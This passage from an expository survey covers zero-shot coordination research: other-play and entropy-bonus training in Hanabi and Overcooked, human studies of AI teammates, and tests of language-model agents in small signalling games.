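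In Hanabi, each designer trains and freezes six self-play agents. The program then picks pairs of actions to swap, such as a colour hint and a number hint, and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen agents still score well. The designer uses the eleven best relabellings for other-play. The resulting agents scored 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour symmetries and 4.02 for self-play. Other-play scored much higher in the earlier experiments because they used a different underlying learning method, so scores are comparable only within one experiment.

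The method was less convincing in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because the agents did much worse in self-play.

### A bonus for randomness

Forkel and colleagues use neither symmetries nor belief models. Reinforcement learning programs often add a small bonus for random behaviour so that agents keep exploring. The bonus is α times the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is zero when an agent always does the same thing and highest when every action is equally likely. Forkel and colleagues found that a much larger α than usual can stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions.

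Their three-action game from the previous section shows how. Its payoffs are:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the partner picks action 1 more often than action 2 by a small margin x, action 1 earns the agent more on average, by 4 times x, so the agent starts to favour it too. That makes action 1 even better for the partner. Without a bonus, the preference grows until both always pick action 1. In another run, chance may lead them to action 2.

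The bonus pushes the probabilities back towards equality. If m is the total probability of actions 1 and 2, a small margin x in the partner's choices produces a margin of about 2mx/α in the agent's. The preference disappears if α is greater than 2m. At the tipping point m is about 0.55, so the threshold is about 1.1. This is consistent with Forkel and colleagues' experiment, where the threshold lay between 1.0 and 1.2.

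With α at 1.2, training leads to a policy that picks action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%, for an average reward of 0.69. But the randomness is needed only during training, so afterwards the designer can make the agent always take its most likely action. Both agents then pick action 3 and earn 1, the most that partners who have never met can reliably get.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy must be symmetry-equivariant: relabelling it by a symmetry gives an end point of training, and there is only one, so relabelling leaves it unchanged.

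The theorem assumes an idealised form of training, with a separate table entry for every possible history and exact, continuous improvement. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to training in separate steps with noisy estimates, which is closer to how agents are trained in practice. Forkel and colleagues have since reported in an erratum that the proof of this extension contained a mistake they have not been able to fix, though they still believe the claim. The theorem also requires that the bonus for randomness apply only to the current choice. If agents also earn credit for reaching situations where they can act randomly later, a large α can encourage arbitrary conventions.

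The evidence for neural networks therefore has to come from experiments. In Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 (0.08 with five players) and then always taking the likeliest action gave these averages:

| Players | Cross-play, low α | Cross-play, high α | Self-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

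The previous best score for two players was 24.30, from a later version of off-belief learning. Forkel and colleagues' own six-level implementation of off-belief learning matched that score but took more than 240 hours to train, compared with more than 40 for the high-entropy agents. The high-entropy agents' score of 24.45 is well above the 21 or so that agents can reach when hints carry only their literal meaning. The agents evidently use conventions, but separate training runs arrive at compatible ones.

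The size of the jump is less certain than the final score. Another set of four runs with α at 0.01, apparently under the same settings, averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. With α at 0.05, the repeat gave 24.48, but only with a suitable value for a second setting, which controls how much training relies on the agent's own predictions of future reward. Other values lowered the cross-play score to 16.18 or 7.94, so raising α alone may not be enough.

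### Where more randomness fails

A large α can also keep agents from learning good policies. Forkel and colleagues varied the penalty for removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. With a penalty of 3, high-entropy agents learned to remove the barrier and earned 7, the best result without a convention. With a penalty of 8, removing it would still earn 2, but the agents ended the game for 1. Bob acts too randomly during training for Alice to risk the larger penalty on his guessing correctly. A smaller α makes Bob reliable, but the agents also settle on a private code for the light.

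Another of their examples resembles the lever game. Two players earn 3 if they match on either of two actions, 2 if they match on a third, and nothing otherwise. The third action is the best choice for strangers. High-entropy training instead makes the first two equally likely and the third less likely, so the final agents choose between the first two at random and average 1.5. The same happens with ten levers. While both players are choosing almost at random, a 1.0 lever pays slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so the agents end up choosing at random among the nine 1.0 levers and score 0.11. Other-play gets 0.9 because it compares the options by what they earn once both players have settled on a policy.

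The method also failed on the Yokai benchmark, where cross-play matched self-play only when α was too high for the agents to learn to play effectively. But in the original Overcooked, cross-play could keep improving up to an α of 0.50, whereas earlier studies had used at most 0.1. Forkel and colleagues recommend trying a wide range of α values and measuring cross-play at each.

### Varied partners and shared attention

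Other work from 2026 prepares agents for differences between partners instead of trying to remove them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise practice partners for entering certain states, which forces them to find other ways of doing the task. In a game where four agents must reach four different destinations, agents trained with these partners averaged 957 in cross-play, compared with 236 for the best rival method. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group practice partners by how well they play together and train a specialist for each group. During a game, the agent infers its partner's intentions and switches to the best-fitting specialist. Benintendi and colleagues instead let agents coordinate on what is visually salient. They show each agent where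 its partner is looking and train both to look at the same relevant objects. The method had the highest cross-play scores of those tested in a five-card game, a foraging game and Overcooked V2, but it depends on agents being able to see each other's focus of attention.

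## Do these agents work with people, and can language-model agents coordinate with strangers?

Other-play agents score higher with people than self-play agents do, but experienced players often dislike playing with them. Later agents trained with off-belief learning earned better ratings. Unlike the agents in earlier sections, language-model agents can use the meanings of words, yet several leading models failed to coordinate in games much simpler than Hanabi.

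### The first tests with people

Hu and colleagues considered a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people. To see whether it was enough, they recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either agent.

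Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. Some decks are harder than others, so Hu and colleagues dealt each deck to two different people, one playing with each agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3.

Teams in this experiment kept their points when they ran out of lives. Under the usual rule those games score zero, so the two averages would have been at most 13.75 and 3.75. Other-play was clearly the better partner, but nearly half of its games with people still ended with the team out of lives.

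Outperforming a self-play agent is also a weak test. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. They expected people to do better with the other-play agent and to prefer it. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

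Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another complained about the other-play agent's response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

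The 19 experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps less when their partner is unpredictable. Experience was associated with higher scores in games with SmartBot, but the association was not significant in games with the other-play agent.

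Siu and colleagues' main explanation is that other-play assumes the partner is also built to play with strangers, but people do not learn Hanabi that way. People usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong, so they learn to play with partners they have practised with. An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions will not follow the ones people know. Siu and colleagues add that some other-play agents have private conventions, which a person would need many games to work out.

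### What makes people like a partner

The same group later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. They rated each agent on teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers compared these ratings with measurements taken when the agents played one another.

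Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people do not object to agents just because they are learned. SmartBot and the other-play agent received similar ratings, unlike in 2021. The 2021 group was mostly experienced players, but its novices also rated the two about equally, so a difference in experience may explain the change.

The other-play agent had the highest average score of the eight when paired with a varied pool of AI agents. But this average did not significantly predict human ratings once the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random. Even the score a human and an AI achieved together predicted the ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20. Two measures of behaviour predicted them slightly better: the variety of an agent's actions (0.30) and how closely one player's move was related to the partner's next move (0.33).

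People also reacted badly to obvious mistakes. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came after the agent should have known the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that if an agent discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points on a 35-point scale. That estimate is shaky because the seven agents behind it made this mistake at most 0.5% of the time. Seven agents are also too few to separate the effect of this mistake from the effects of their other differences.

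### People with human strangers

Playing with human partners does not guarantee a good score either. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained two agents on about 240,000 games from an online site. One learned the best reply to a model that imitated human players. The other used a better model of human play, avoided moves that people would be unlikely to make, and looked ahead during the game to catch serious errors. This is ad hoc teamwork, not zero-shot coordination, because the designers studied the population their agents would meet.

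Each of 56 volunteers played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. A game scored zero if the players lost all their lives. The volunteers averaged 17.18 with the more elaborate agent, 16.73 with the simpler one and 14.54 with the experts, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of this order.

Volunteers who called themselves experts did better with the hired experts, averaging 23.14, than with the more elaborate agent, averaging 19.29. Beginners averaged only 9.12 with the experts but 14.47 with the agent. Lack of skill cannot fully explain the beginners' low score with the experts, since they did better with the agent. Experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, and a beginner may not know what an expert's hints imply.

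### Imitation people as test partners

Experiments like these are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built artificial partners that play like people (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They first trained networks on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the site hanab.live to predict the move a person made in each position.

Imitation alone produced fragile players. In positions that rarely arose in the human games, the networks made mistakes that led to more unfamiliar positions. The three-player versions lost all their lives in about 66% to 76% of games. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated behaviour. The training minimises

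(1 − λ) × (the usual self-play loss) + λ × D(imitation, new policy),

where D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the imitation, and λ sets how much this counts. After this training the partners lost all their lives in fewer than 1 game in 200. The two-player versions still predicted 63% of human moves correctly, only slightly fewer than before.

The researchers keep these partners on their own server so that nobody can train against them. A team that registers an agent gets 1,000 games. The first results, with lost games scoring zero, included these:

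| Agent | Two players, average | Two players, median | Three players, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
| Best reply to imitated humans | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| The human-like partners themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

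Off-belief learning came within two points of the human-like partners without using any human games. The best-reply agent learned from the small set of games that the researchers released, which included 1,858 two-player games. Other-play was less reliable. At least half of its two-player games scored 19 or more, but the rest must have averaged below 9.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, lost all its lives in at least half of its two-player games. Giving it a description of the human conventions nearly doubled its average score. It did better with three players, but Dizdarević and colleagues could run only 100 games with it, so its scores are less certain.

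All the human games came from players who use one family of conventions, and the released games average more than 23 points. The partners therefore resemble practised members of one community rather than the board-game club players of 2020. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested these partners against real people, which they say is the ultimate check.

### A cat, a dog and a light

Newer language models do better at Hanabi, but it is hard to tell how much of their score comes from coordination. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), the strongest models averaged about 15 points, but a separate program worked out what each player could deduce, and teams kept their points after losing all their lives. A low score could come from poor planning, a faulty memory of earlier hints or a wrong guess about the partner.

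Hayler and colleagues therefore used small games that each test one kind of coordination. One is the cat-and-dog game from the previous section, in which Alice can use a light to signal which animal it is, or take a penalty of 5 to remove the wall between the players so that Bob can see the animal. In their version, Bob can also decline to guess and receive a reward of 0.5.

As before, players earn 10 if they read the light the same way and lose 10 if they read it in opposite ways, while removing the wall always earns 5. If Alice thinks Bob shares her convention with probability q, and expects him to guess, signalling earns an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is more than 5 only if q is above 75%. A stranger is as likely to use one convention as the other, so Alice should remove the wall.

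The researchers gave each model the full rules, said that it would play with other agents and told it to aim for a high score with them. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that neither convention was better but decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and the pair lost 10 points.

Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times to measure how often this happened. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob learns nothing from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall.

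A model that always treats the same convention as natural should be able to earn 10 with a copy of itself. Gemini 3 Pro could, because it always used "on" for the cat. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it relied on the light more and removed the wall only about 5% of the time. But it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal didn't distinguish them.

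More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of trials, far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall at low reasoning effort to removing it 74% of the time at high effort, and Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%. But GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared convention that did not exist. These results are too mixed to predict how a later model will play.

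### When words help

Language models read a description of the game in words, so they can coordinate on meanings, much as people use focal points.

In one game, a player shows a card from their own hand to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Sometimes the best hint looks nothing like the target. The partner can infer that the player would have shown a matching card if they had meant any of the other cards, so the target must be the one left over. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such inferences about as well as people did in an earlier study.

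Names can also conflict with the best strategy. Hayler and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 to write programs for Tiny Hanabi, a game in which the first player can choose A, B or C to signal which of two cards they hold. In the original version, only one signalling code earns the maximum score of 10, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. Many programs instead followed alphabetical order and used A for card 1. Programs from different models averaged 6.48 when paired.

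The researchers then changed the payoffs so that both codes earn 10. The programs now agreed on the alphabetical code and averaged 9.53, even though coordination should be harder when the payoffs no longer single out one code. An agent that could not read the names would have to settle for a safe 8.

However, alphabetical order is an unreliable way to reach agreement. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). In the cat-and-dog game, some programs paired the cat with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with "off".

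In another game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would work if everyone chose it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one with the higher payoff, so their programs did not match.

### A shared page of principles

These language-model agents are not trained for a particular game, so their closest equivalent to a shared learning rule is the short text of principles mentioned earlier, which Hayler and colleagues call a coordination-friendly definition. Their hand-written version rules out replaceable signals. Under it, the agent must also reject a plan that gives two interchangeable players different roles if those roles could just as well be swapped.

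This worked in every run of the cat-and-dog game. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination and ran five games for each. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, but every game scored exactly 5 with it. With worked examples of good coordination from three other games instead, the averages still ranged from −1 to 7.

Across nine games, the text reduced the rate of serious failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These tests paired each model with itself, so they are weaker evidence about strangers than the cat-and-dog result. Four of the games show how the gains and costs varied, with the figure before the arrow measured without the text and the figure after it with the text:

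| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, average score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% → 0% | 95.80 → 50.00 | 16% → 0% | 82.71 → 50.00 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Fragile bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.69 → −15.86 | 10% → 10% | −13.00 → −13.72 |

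The main drawback appears in the ten-round game, which repeats the cat-and-dog problem with levers in place of animals and shapes in place of the light. The players can gamble on a signal in the first round, see what it meant, and use the same meaning in the other nine. The gamble is worth 0 on average and the later rounds earn 10 each, for a total of about 90. Agents with the text instead gave up some reward in every round to reveal the answer, and earned 50 in total.

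Hayler and colleagues count this as an improvement in the failure rate, because a failure in this game means a score of 49.5 or less. The same thing happens in a harder version of the game. So in two of the games where each model "improved", its average score fell by more than a third.

The fragile bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long. The text prevented these collapses, each of which had lost Grok 4.1 Fast 1,000 points. But the players more often stood waiting for each other. One has to go first, though it doesn't matter which, and waiting too long counts as a failure.

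The text helped agents that write programs much less, with clear gains only in the cat-and-dog game and the game with the red arrow. Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 search for a better text by repeatedly revising drafts and testing them on two of the games. The result was about a third as long and told agents to prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with it than with the hand-written text, but neither text raised scores in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers.

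Hayler and colleagues think too much caution is better than confidently relying on a convention the partner may not share. They note that off-belief learning would also miss the chance in the ten-round game, because it treats a partner's past moves as random and so ignores any convention the two have just formed.
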